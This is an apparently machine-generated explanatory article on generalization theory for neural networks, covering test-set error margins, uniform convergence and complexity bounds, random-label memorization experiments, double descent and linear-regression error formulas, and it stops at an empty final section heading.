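# Predicting Where Neural Networks Fail and by How Much

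## What can be predicted about a model's errors, and what a test set already tells

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". Its output also depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer sets automatically using examples. Nobody writes down the rule the finished network uses to separate cats from dogs, so nobody can inspect that rule to find the photographs it will get wrong. Instead, engineers count the network's mistakes on examples they have set aside, and theorists try to prove limits on the mistakes it can make on examples nobody has collected yet. Counting works very well for estimating the average error on familiar kinds of input, but much less well for almost everything else one might want to know.

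### How training works

The standard task in this field is classification, which means sorting each input into one of a fixed list of classes. The data are labelled examples, such as photographs paired with their correct classes. The network is a chain of layers. Each layer combines a list of numbers using a table of parameters, then applies a simple non-linear step, often replacing every negative number with zero. Without that step, the whole chain would be equivalent to a single linear function, as Nagarajan notes in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), and a linear function is far too simple to recognise a cat in a photograph.

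Training starts from random parameter values. The computer runs the training examples through the network and calculates a loss, a number that grows as the outputs move away from the correct labels. It then works out the gradient: for every parameter, how fast the loss rises when that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step in the opposite direction and repeats the process many times. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, write one step as

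$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of all parameters after $t$ steps, $m$ is the number of training examples, $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Most people use the stochastic version, which saves time by averaging the gradient over a small batch of examples at each step.

The training error is the share of mistakes a model makes on the examples used to train it, and the test error is the share it makes on fresh examples from the same source. The generalization gap is the test error minus the training error. People really want to know the true error, which is the share of mistakes over an endless stream of fresh examples, but a test set can only estimate it. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that nobody can calculate the true error exactly, because no such stream is available.

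### Three questions about a network's mistakes

Someone who asks whether a network is reliable may want to know how large its average error is, which inputs it makes errors on, or how bad its worst case is.

Two networks with the same average error can fail on different inputs. Suppose each misclassifies 5% of photographs, but one makes its mistakes more or less at random, while the other gets most night-time photographs wrong and nearly everything else right. Someone choosing between them would need to know where the errors fall to see that the second network shouldn't be used in a car.

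The worst case is a separate matter. It includes inputs deliberately altered to cause a mistake and failures so rare that ordinary testing usually misses them. If a failure occurs on one input in a million, a test of 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including one, but a service that handles ten million inputs would have about ten such failures on average.

### What 10,000 test images are worth

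The average error is the easy one. Take a finished network and a fresh test image. The network either gets the image wrong or it doesn't, so each image behaves like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "mistake" with a probability equal to the true error. The measured error is the average of $n$ such tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963, limits how far an average of this kind can stray:

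$$P\big(|\text{measured error} - \text{true error}| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To get a margin of error, set the right-hand side equal to the risk $\delta$ one is willing to run and solve for $\varepsilon$. *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (2021) goes through exactly this calculation for a fixed classifier, and the result is

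$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 test images and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is about 3.69 and the margin is 0.0136, or 1.36 percentage points. So if a network misclassifies 500 of the 10,000 images, its true error lies between 3.64% and 6.36%, with 95% confidence. This means that at least 95% of the test sets we could have drawn would give an interval that contains the true error.

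The formula does not include the number of parameters or anything about how training went, so the same margin holds for a network with ten parameters and for one with a trillion. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. *Dive into Deep Learning* includes an exercise on how many examples are needed to estimate the error to within 0.0001 with 99.9% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives about 380 million.

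The inequality is also conservative, because it does not use the size of the error. When the true error is near 5%, the usual bell-curve approximation gives a 95% margin of roughly 0.43 percentage points for the same 10,000 images. By either calculation, 10,000 images are enough to measure an average error to within a point or so.

### The conditions behind the margin

All of this depends on where the test examples came from and what people did with them beforehand.

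The formula requires independent examples. Ten thousand frames from a single video amount to fewer than ten thousand independent examples, because a network that misreads one frame will probably misread the next.

Test examples must also come from the same source as the inputs the network will receive in use. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from students on a university campus. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, without detecting the disease. The book also describes a roadside detector for self-driving cars whose developers added synthetic images from a game engine to the training data. The detector did well on test images from the same engine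 but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector relied on it. In a case like this, Hoeffding's inequality still gives a correct margin for the error rate on images from the engine, but that margin doesn't apply to the error rate on the road.

Finally, the guarantee requires that nobody used the test examples to choose the network. Suppose a team tests 20 networks on one test set and reports the best. Each score has up to a 5% chance of falling outside its margin, and these chances can add up to 100%, so there is no longer a guarantee that all 20 scores fall within their margins. If the team fixed all 20 networks before looking at any score, replacing $\ln(2/\delta)$ with $\ln(40/\delta)$ restores the guarantee and widens the margin from 1.36 to 1.83 points. This correction fails once the team uses earlier scores to design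 its next network, because information about the test set has then leaked into the design. This problem is known as adaptive overfitting. *Dive into Deep Learning* calls the theoretical worst case bleak but adds that it may be too conservative in practice.

### Why the training error needs a different argument

The same formula does not work for training error, even though training sets are usually larger than test sets. With 50,000 training images it would give a margin of only 0.61 points, and Nagarajan explains why that margin would be wrong.

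For any one function, there are some unlucky datasets on which it looks much better than it is. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that these datasets are rare, but it doesn't identify them, and they can differ from function to function. Training searches for a function that looks good on one particular dataset, so it can easily find a function for which that dataset is unlucky. The inequality doesn't rule out this happening every time.

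If 1,024 classifiers answer the same ten yes-or-no training questions by tossing a coin, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect score, so on average one of them gets all ten right. A search for the lowest training error will pick that one, though its true error is 50%. A lookup table that stores every training example with its label and guesses on everything else is worse still, because its training error is zero whatever the data.

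### Uniform convergence and its price

Uniform convergence is a stronger guarantee than one for a single function fixed in advance. It requires that, on most datasets, the training error and the true error be close for every function in the class at once. If it holds, the guarantee covers whichever function training picks. The two guarantees differ in where "for every $f$" appears. Hoeffding's inequality has the form "for every $f$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is small", while uniform convergence has the form "with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $f$, the gap is small".

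When the class $\mathcal{F}$ contains a finite number of functions, $|\mathcal{F}|$, the proof takes two steps, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out. A single function has a chance of at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ of looking better than it is by $\varepsilon$ or more. The chance that at least one function in the class does so is at most the sum of the separate chances, $|\mathcal{F}|\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving gives, for every function in the class,

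$$\text{true error} - \text{training error} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{F}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The new term, $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$, accounts for having searched the class. Because it is a logarithm, it stays small for modest classes. With 10,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the limit on the gap is 1.2 points for a single function and 2.9 points for a class of a million.

The formula is not useful for a typical neural network. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) discusses an image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters and 50,000 training images. If a computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, the class contains 2 to the power of 32 × 1,649,402 possible networks, and $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ is about 36.6 million. The formula then limits the gap to roughly 1,900%.

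The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is a finer measure of a class than the number of functions in it. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can separate three suitably placed points into any two groups, but they can't do this for four points, however they are placed, so their VC dimension is three. Other measures, such as Rademacher complexity, are based on how well the class can fit random labels on the actual data. For many families of networks, the VC dimension grows with the number of parameters, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* concludes that the resulting limit becomes useless once the parameters outnumber the examples.

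### Bounds, vacuous bounds and the fear of too many parameters

A generalization bound is a proven upper limit on the test error or the generalization gap. It can be computed without test data and holds with a stated probability. Most bounds add a complexity term to the training error, as in the formula above. A bound is vacuous when it is no tighter than a limit already known without it. For example, a bound of 1,900% on the gap is vacuous because no gap can exceed 100%. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives the example of a guarantee that a network will misread fewer than 500% of handwritten digits. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter standard, calling a bound vacuous if the error it allows is no better than that of random guessing.

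A vacuous bound is true, but it is too loose to show whether the network will do well or badly. One reason it is so loose is that it must cover the worst function the network can represent. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) observes that for realistic networks one can construct a function with almost no training error but a true error near 50% on a two-class problem. The bound must allow for that function even if training would never produce it.

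For decades, though, people took the warning at face value. If a model has more parameters than examples, many different parameter settings fit the data perfectly, and most of them might be fitting accidents of the sample, which is called overfitting. Chatterjee and Zielinski repeat a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with five. Textbooks drew test error as a U-shaped curve that falls and then rises as a model gains parameters, while training error keeps falling. The practical advice was therefore to keep the model small, penalise large parameter values, or stop training before the fit becomes perfect. But modern networks routinely have far more parameters than training examples, and many of them still do well on new data.

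### Why anyone wants a bound when a test set exists

A good test set is usually the better tool for someone who only needs to know the average error of one finished network. But labelled examples are expensive, and the network cannot train on those held back for testing. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) argues for bounds that come from the training data alone, partly because they would free the held-back examples for training.

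The main scientific reason to predict a network's error without held-out data is to explain why it generalizes. A low test error shows only that it does. Nagarajan proposes that an explanation of the network's success should use no more information than the network had in training, which rules out held-out data. Gastpar and colleagues likewise describe a validation set as a measurement after the fact, whereas a meaningful bound would predict how learning algorithms behave under a wide range of conditions.

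Such a theory would also help people compare designs before building them. Even a bound ten times too large could be useful for this if it rose and fell with the real gap, for instance as the training set grew or the labels became noisier. Some current work on better bounds does not rely on uniform convergence. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) calculates how far changes to the training set could alter the course of training, on the principle that a network that barely depends on any single example should generalize. It reports substantially tighter bounds than earlier sound ones on image and language tasks.

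A test set is a finite list, so it cannot establish a claim such as "no change this small to this photograph will alter the answer", which covers more inputs than anyone could ever list. Only a proof, or an argument from known properties of the network, can support such a claim. The bounds described so far concern an average over the same source as the training data. Like a test set, they give no information about unfamiliar inputs or the single worst input.

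## Networks that fit random labels

A bound that depends only on a network's size has the same value whether the training labels are right or wrong. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network on correctly labelled images, then trained the same kind of network on the same images with random labels. The second network can only guess on new images, because its training labels had nothing to do with what the images showed. If it fits the random labels, its generalization gap will therefore be far larger than the first network's. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) explained in the republished version, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, that a measure with the same value in both runs cannot be a good measure of generalization.

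### How the experiment worked

Zhang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as dogs and airplanes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained reduced versions of Inception and the older AlexNet, which are both convolutional networks and slide small filters across an image to pick up local patterns. They also trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next and have no built-in structure for handling images. All of these networks were overparameterized, meaning that they had more parameters than training examples, and each had at least 24 times as many. The team also trained a full-size Inception network on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

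They ran the training under six conditions:

- true labels
- partly corrupted labels, where each label had a fixed chance of being swapped for a random class
- random labels for every image
- shuffled pixels, with one rearrangement of the pixels applied to all images
- random pixels, with a different rearrangement for each image
- Gaussian noise in place of the images, with the same mean and variance as the real data

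Each image kept the same random label throughout training, so the network saw the same pairing repeatedly. The team did not adjust the step size or any other setting to make the random labels easier to fit.

One would expect training to stall when there is nothing to learn. Instead, the networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. These are the CIFAR-10 results without any of the usual measures against overfitting:

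| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. For the small Inception network, changing only the labels raised the generalization gap from about 14 to about 90 percentage points.

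The networks took longer to fit random labels than true ones, but only by a small constant factor. They also fitted the scrambled images, and the loss started to fall sooner on random pixels and Gaussian noise than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images are easier to tell apart because they differ more from one another than two photographs of dogs do. On ImageNet with random labels, the network reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy, about what guessing among 1,000 classes would give.

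The CIFAR-10 networks fitted the whole training set at every level of label corruption, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as more labels were corrupted. So a network can learn the real pattern in the correct labels and also memorize the wrong ones. Memorization here means fitting a training label that could not have been inferred from the other examples.

### Rademacher complexity

Because Rademacher complexity is based on how well a class of functions can fit random labels, the experiment comes close to measuring it directly. Take a problem with two classes, written $+1$ and $-1$. For each of $n$ training images $x_i$, toss a fair coin to get a random label $\sigma_i$. Then find the function $h$ in the class $\mathcal{H}$ whose answers match these labels best, and average the result over many rounds of coin tosses:

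$$\text{complexity of } \mathcal{H} = \text{average over } \sigma \text{ of } \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}$$

The fraction equals one minus twice the share of labels that $h$ gets wrong. A class with only one function gets half the labels wrong on average, so its complexity is 0. A class that can match every possible labelling has a complexity of 1.

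LORIA's *Error bounds for binary classification based on Rademacher averages* gives the resulting bound for two-class problems. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function in the class satisfies

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{H}) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\mathfrak{R}_n$ is the complexity averaged over possible sets of $n$ images. With 50,000 images and 95% confidence, the last term is only about half a percentage point. If the training error is zero, the bound beats a coin toss only when the complexity is below roughly 0.49, which means that even the best function in the class must get about a quarter of the random labels wrong. The networks in the experiment got almost none wrong. Their complexity is therefore about 1, and the bound says that the error is at most 100%. CIFAR-10 has ten classes rather than two, but Zhang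 and colleagues note that the same observations hold for related two-class problems. The VC dimension runs into the same trouble.

Fitting random labels shows that a network's function class is large, but failing to fit them would not have shown that the class was small. Rademacher complexity depends on the function in the class that best fits the random labels, and training might not find it. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes using random labels to measure memorization in each layer of a network, by attaching extra outputs to the layers and measuring how accurately they predict the labels.

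### Stability and regularization

Uniform stability is a property of the training algorithm rather than of the class of functions. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing one example in any training set changes the loss on any input by at most some small amount $\beta$. The expected generalization gap is then at most $\beta$.

The definition of $\beta$ covers every training set, including sets with random labels. Suppose a photograph of a dog has the label "airplane", and the network has memorized it. If that example is removed, nothing in the remaining data links that photograph to "airplane", so the network's answer for it will probably change. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1, a gap of 90 points on random labels means that $\beta$ is at least about 0.9, and the same $\beta$ applies to the run with true labels. Weaker kinds of stability take the data into account, but Zhang and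 colleagues say that they have been hard to use effectively.

The other standard explanation for why networks generalize was regularization, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting. Examples are weight decay (penalizing large parameter values), dropout (switching off random units during training) and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the images). If these techniques made networks generalize, removing them should ruin test accuracy on true labels, and adding them should prevent networks from fitting random labels.

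Networks can generalize without regularization and can fit random labels with it. Removing random cropping and weight decay lowered the small Inception network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 77.84% to 59.80% without regularization, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. The small Inception network still fitted 100% of the random labels with weight decay, and it reached 99.28% with random flips and rotations after longer training, but AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels. Regularization improves accuracy, but it doesn't account for most of the difference between training on true labels and training on random ones.

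### A small network that fits any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that it takes surprisingly few parameters to fit arbitrary labels. Given any $n$ distinct inputs, each a list of $d$ numbers, a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can produce any $n$ outputs. The network computes

$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(a\cdot x - b_j,\, 0)$$

with $d$ parameters in $a$, $n$ thresholds $b_j$ and $n$ weights $w_j$.

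First, we choose $a$ so that the number $a\cdot x$ is different for every training input, and we order the inputs by this number. We put the first threshold just below the first input's value, the second between the first and second values, and so on. Unit $j$ then outputs zero for every input before the $j$-th. Only the first unit responds to the first input, so we can set $w_1$ to give any output we want there. The first two units respond to the second input, and since $w_1$ is already fixed, we set $w_2$ to make up the difference. We set the remaining weights the same way, one input at a time.

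For example, a network with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 can output 1, 0 and 1 for inputs at positions 1, 2 and 3. The first input requires $0.5w_1 = 1$, so $w_1 = 2$. At the second input the first unit contributes 3, so $w_2 = -6$ brings the total back to 0. At the third input these two units contribute $5 - 9 = -4$, so $w_3 = 10$ brings the total to 1.

Zhang and colleagues cropped the CIFAR-10 images to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour values each, so each image consists of 2,352 numbers. The construction therefore needs 102,352 parameters for all 50,000 images, and the small Inception network has about 16 times as many. The theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist for a specially designed network. In the experiment, ordinary training found such parameters in standard networks.

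### What follows, and what doesn't

A method that predicts the generalization gap from only the architecture, its size, the training algorithm and the number of examples must give the same answer for both runs, because all of these were the same. The gap was 14 points in one run and 90 in the other, so the answer can't be right for both. If the method gives a bound that holds for all data, the bound must be at least 90 points. Adding the images without their labels as an input doesn't help, because the images were the same too.

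However, the labels and the trained parameters did differ, so the experiment does not rule out bounds that use either. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeated the experiment on several architectures and found that the inner layers had low rank after training on true labels and much higher rank after training on random ones. A layer's rank is the number of independent directions in which its table of parameters can move the output, so a low-rank layer is simpler than its size suggests.

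A measure must at least tell the two runs apart, but one that does can still be a poor guide to test error. One candidate is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. For linear models, Zhang and colleagues show that stochastic gradient descent, started from zero, finds the exact fit with the smallest norm. But when they fitted such a model to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, preprocessing the images raised the norm from about 220 to 390 and cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

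Not every way of training a large network will fit random labels. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, studied a two-stage procedure. The first stage trains a large network without labels, for instance to give similar outputs for similar images. The second stage freezes that network and uses the labels to fit only a simple classifier to its outputs. As they added label noise, training and test accuracy fell together, whereas ordinary training kept reaching 100% on the training set. Under assumptions that they checked by experiment, they proved a bound on the gap between training and test accuracy that depends on the complexity of the simple classifier, however large the frozen network is. The bound was non-vacuous for many of the models they tried on CIFAR-10.

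People still disagree about how much theory the experiment overturned. Andrew Gordon Wilson has replied that the results don't require new theory, while Nagarajan and Kolter have argued that uniform convergence can fail even when restricted to the networks that training finds.

### Patterns first, noise later

To test whether networks memorize real data as they do noise, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared training on the two in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained an MLP for a single pass through the data from each of 100 random starts, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network was consistently right or consistently wrong on many examples, as expected if only some of them fit simple patterns. When the inputs were noise, the differences in error rate between examples were no larger than chance would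 produce.

They then replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones and tracked accuracy on held-out data. This accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. The network's function also became more complicated at this stage, as changes too small for a person to notice changed its answer on more and more images.

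Arpit and colleagues were more positive about regularization than Zhang and colleagues. They found that well-tuned dropout could hinder memorization of random labels without reducing accuracy on real data. This is compatible with the earlier results, since a technique can slow memorization without making it impossible. They concluded that any measure of capacity that ignores the dataset is unlikely to explain generalization. Their networks were small, but they learned patterns before noise, which explains why stopping training early can help when some labels are wrong.

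### What the layers learn from random labels

Random labels contain no information about the images, but the first layer of a network trained on them still learns structure from the images themselves. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, showed that this layer's parameters align with the principal components of the data, which are the directions in which small patches of the images vary most. They proved this for normally distributed inputs, where, if the labels are random, directions differ only in how much the inputs vary along them.

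Networks that were first trained on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images often learned a second set of images faster than networks starting from scratch. But in some settings they learned more slowly, because many units in the later layers had stopped responding to the new images.

Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, measured how much useful information about images a network retains when it is trained on random labels. They took the list of numbers that the network computes for each image just before its final layers, and classified each test image by the true labels of the 20 training images with the most similar lists. On CIFAR-10, a network with random parameters scored 40.6% on this test. Training on random labels reduced the score to 12.4%, but training on random labels with data augmentation raised it to 76.2%, even though the network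 still memorized every random label in its final layers. They argue that the network doesn't have the capacity to memorize every altered copy of every image separately, so it has to learn what the copies of one image have in common, which also helps it recognise objects.

In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) found something similar in networks trained on partly corrupted labels, without relying on augmentation. In all but one of their cases, a simple classifier applied to an inner layer was significantly more accurate on test images than the network's own output, and in the best cases it more than doubled the accuracy. So a network with poor test accuracy may still contain the information needed to do better.

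### Twenty networks, one set of random labels

Two networks that have memorized the same random labels give the same answers on the training images. They may or may not agree on new images, depending on how they memorize. If each network copied the label of the most similar training image, and both judged similarity in the same way, they would agree on every new image.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested this with 20 small convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. All 20 trained on CIFAR-10 with the same random labels. For each image, a network outputs a probability for every class, and Attri and Guth measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

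$$\text{JSD} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

where $p_m$ is the prediction of network $m$, $\bar p$ is the average prediction of all $M$ networks, and $H$ is the entropy, which is high when a prediction is spread over many classes. The divergence is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities. It is large when each is confident of a different class.

On the training images, disagreement between the networks fell almost to zero. On new images, the networks became more confident and disagreed more as training went on, while their accuracy stayed near chance. Networks trained on true labels disagreed much less on new images, which fits earlier findings that disagreement between networks can be used to estimate test error. The disagreement under random labels was slightly lower than it would have been if each network's top class were independent of the others', so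 the networks may still have had something in common. But a particular network's answer for a particular new image depended on its random starting point, so it could not be predicted from the images, labels, architecture and training settings alone.

Attri and Guth also counted how many passes through the training set a network needed to fit 95% of it. The number fell as the training set grew, even with random labels. Their fitted curve gives about 59 passes for 3,125 examples and about 36 for 50,000. It is unclear why adding unrelated examples would make each one easier to memorize, and Attri and Guth do not identify the mechanism. Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite with MLPs, which needed more passes to fit larger sets of noisy data.

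The difference could come from the architecture or the training settings, and the new evidence is limited. Attri and Guth used one small dataset and one family of small networks, with about 15 hours on a single graphics processor. They ran each configuration in the training-time experiment only once. With random pixels, the advantage of larger training sets disappeared when they increased the batch size and step size along with the training set size.

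## Fitting noisy and rare examples exactly: when it is harmless and when it is not

Large networks can fit wrong labels exactly and still do well on new inputs. For linear regression, theorists can calculate how much error such a fit adds on average. The added error ranges from almost none to enough to make the model worse than useless, depending on the number of parameters and how the inputs vary. Even when fitting wrong labels barely lowers a network's average accuracy, the network can still give wrong answers very close to inputs that it gets right.

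### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, measured test error as they enlarged models past the interpolation threshold, the size at which training error reaches zero. Below the threshold, test error followed the U-shaped curve shown in textbooks. It peaked at the threshold, then fell again, usually to below the bottom of the U. They named this shape double descent.

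Their clearest example is a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random parameters. Training sets only the weights that the second layer gives to the first layer's $N$ random features. They trained it on 10,000 MNIST digits, and when several sets of weights fitted the digits exactly, they chose the set with the smallest norm. With 10,000 features, the model could only just fit its training digits and could not classify new ones. As they added more features, its accuracy on new digits rose sharply and overtook that of the best small model.

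Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve when they trained an ordinary network with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. The network had to match ten outputs for each digit, so the threshold came at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, also showed double descent.

Every model past the threshold has zero training error, so training error can't explain why the larger ones do better. Belkin and colleagues point to the norm of the weights. In the random-feature experiment, the norm was largest at the threshold and shrank as the model grew further. A larger model can represent more of the functions that pass through the training data, and some of these are smoother. When Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points, the scaled norm was about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000, and the curve fitted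 with 4,000 was visibly smoother.

The peak is easy to miss because it occupies a narrow range of model sizes, and most people regularize their models or stop training early, which flattens it. Double descent also predates deep learning. Andrew Gordon Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to work by Manfred Opper about three decades earlier and shows that it also occurs in linear models.

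### Larger models, longer training and more data

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the same curve in modern networks. They varied the width of ResNet18, a widely used 18-layer convolutional network, from a few filters per layer up to the standard size. In one experiment they gave 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images a random wrong label and trained each network for 4,000 passes through the data. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak near the width at which the networks first fitted the training set, and fell again.

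The peak depended on the data. With the original CIFAR-10 labels, the curve flattened near the threshold instead of peaking. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a peak appeared even without added noise. Data augmentation moved the peak towards larger networks, since a network needs more capacity to fit the altered copies as well.

To cover all these cases, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure. It is the largest number of examples on which the procedure reaches a training error close to zero:

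$$\text{EMC} = \max\{\,n : \text{average training error on } n \text{ examples} \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

They hypothesize that any change that raises the complexity should reduce test error when this number is well below or well above the number of training examples, but can increase it when the two numbers are close.

Longer training also raises the complexity, so a large network can pass through the trouble zone while it trains. With noisy labels, Nakkiran and colleagues found that test error fell, rose and fell again as training continued. Adding examples can move a model that was past the zone back into it. When they trained Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, to translate German into English, some model sizes did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000.

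The hypothesis allows only rough forecasts. Nakkiran and colleagues had no principled way to choose $\varepsilon$ (they used 0.1) and could not predict how wide the trouble zone would be. The complexity also depends on the labels and the training procedure, so the number of parameters alone does not locate the peak, and one has to train networks to measure the complexity.

Later work suggests that many people will never encounter double descent. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found stronger peaks as label noise increased, but concluded that a peak at the interpolation threshold is not universal in deep learning. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, and suggests early stopping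 as a possible reason. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that well-timed early stopping often removed the effect, though a peak remained for ResNets on CIFAR-100.

### A case where a formula gives the error

In linear regression, the model multiplies each feature of an input by a coefficient and adds up the results. Suppose the true answers are also such a sum, plus random noise with variance $s^2$. Suppose too that the features are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, and that the squares of the true coefficients add up to $r^2$. Let $g$ be the number of parameters divided by the number of examples.

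When $g$ is above 1, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly, and gradient descent from zero again finds the one with the smallest norm. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, proved that, as the numbers of parameters and examples grow together, the error of this solution approaches

$$\text{excess error} = \begin{cases} s^2\,\dfrac{g}{1-g} & \text{if } g < 1,\\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac{1}{g}\right) + \dfrac{s^2}{g-1} & \text{if } g > 1.\end{cases}$$

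The excess error is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the true answer without noise. In their simulations with only 200 examples, the errors already lay close to this curve. For $s^2 = 1$ and $r^2 = 5$, the formula gives:

| $g$ | Error from missing part of the signal | Error from fitting noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
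| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of 5. The fitted model has a higher excess error than this when $g$ is between 0.83 and 1.25.

A small example shows where the peak comes from. Two training inputs have two features each, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.1)$. Both true coefficients are zero, but noise changes the second label from 0 to 1. Fitting the first example exactly requires the first coefficient to be 0. The second coefficient must then be 10 to fit the second label, because the second feature is only 0.1. On new inputs with features of ordinary size, the average squared error is 100. Suppose the inputs also have a third feature, with values 0 and 1 on the two training inputs. The exact fit with the smallest coefficients then puts about 0.99 on the third feature and 0.10 on the second, and the average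 squared error drops to about 0.99.

With as many parameters as training examples ($g = 1$), there is only one exact fit. Some combinations of features barely vary in the training data, so fitting noise along them takes very large coefficients. Extra features make it possible to fit the same noise with smaller coefficients, so the test error due to noise falls as $g$ rises above 1.

In this setting, however, the error does not fall as low in the second descent as in the first. Its minimum in the second descent is about 3.47, at $g = 1.81$, more than three times the error at $g = 0.5$. The training examples give information about only as many directions as there are examples, and the smallest-norm solution is zero in the remaining directions. At $g = 2$ it misses half of the signal, and as $g$ grows the error approaches 5, the error from always predicting zero.

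The formula also shows how more data can increase error, the subject of *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). With 1,000 features, raising the number of examples from 500 to 909 lowers $g$ from 2 to 1.1 and raises the excess error from 3.5 to about 10.5. With 2,000 examples, the excess error falls to 1.

Large models do have the lowest error under other assumptions. Hastie and colleagues studied a case in which every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden quantities, and the answer depends on those quantities, so each extra feature adds information about them. For natural choices of the settings, the error keeps falling as $g$ increases and is lowest for the largest models, much as people observe with neural networks. The second descent can also reach a lower error than the first when a small model leaves out features that matter.

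An exact fit is often avoidable. Ridge regression penalizes large coefficients, so it does not fit every label exactly. Hastie and colleagues proved that when the features are independent and equally scaled, ridge regression with the best penalty beats the exact fit at every $g$, and that testing on held-out training examples can find that penalty. When the features measure a few hidden quantities, the best penalty shrinks to zero for very large models, so an exact fit does as well as ridge regression with any penalty.

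It is uncertain how far this carries over to neural networks. A very wide network whose parameters hardly change during training behaves approximately like a linear model, with features fixed by its random initial parameters. But most useful networks learn their features, and Hastie and colleagues warn that this could change the behaviour significantly.

### When fitting noise costs almost nothing

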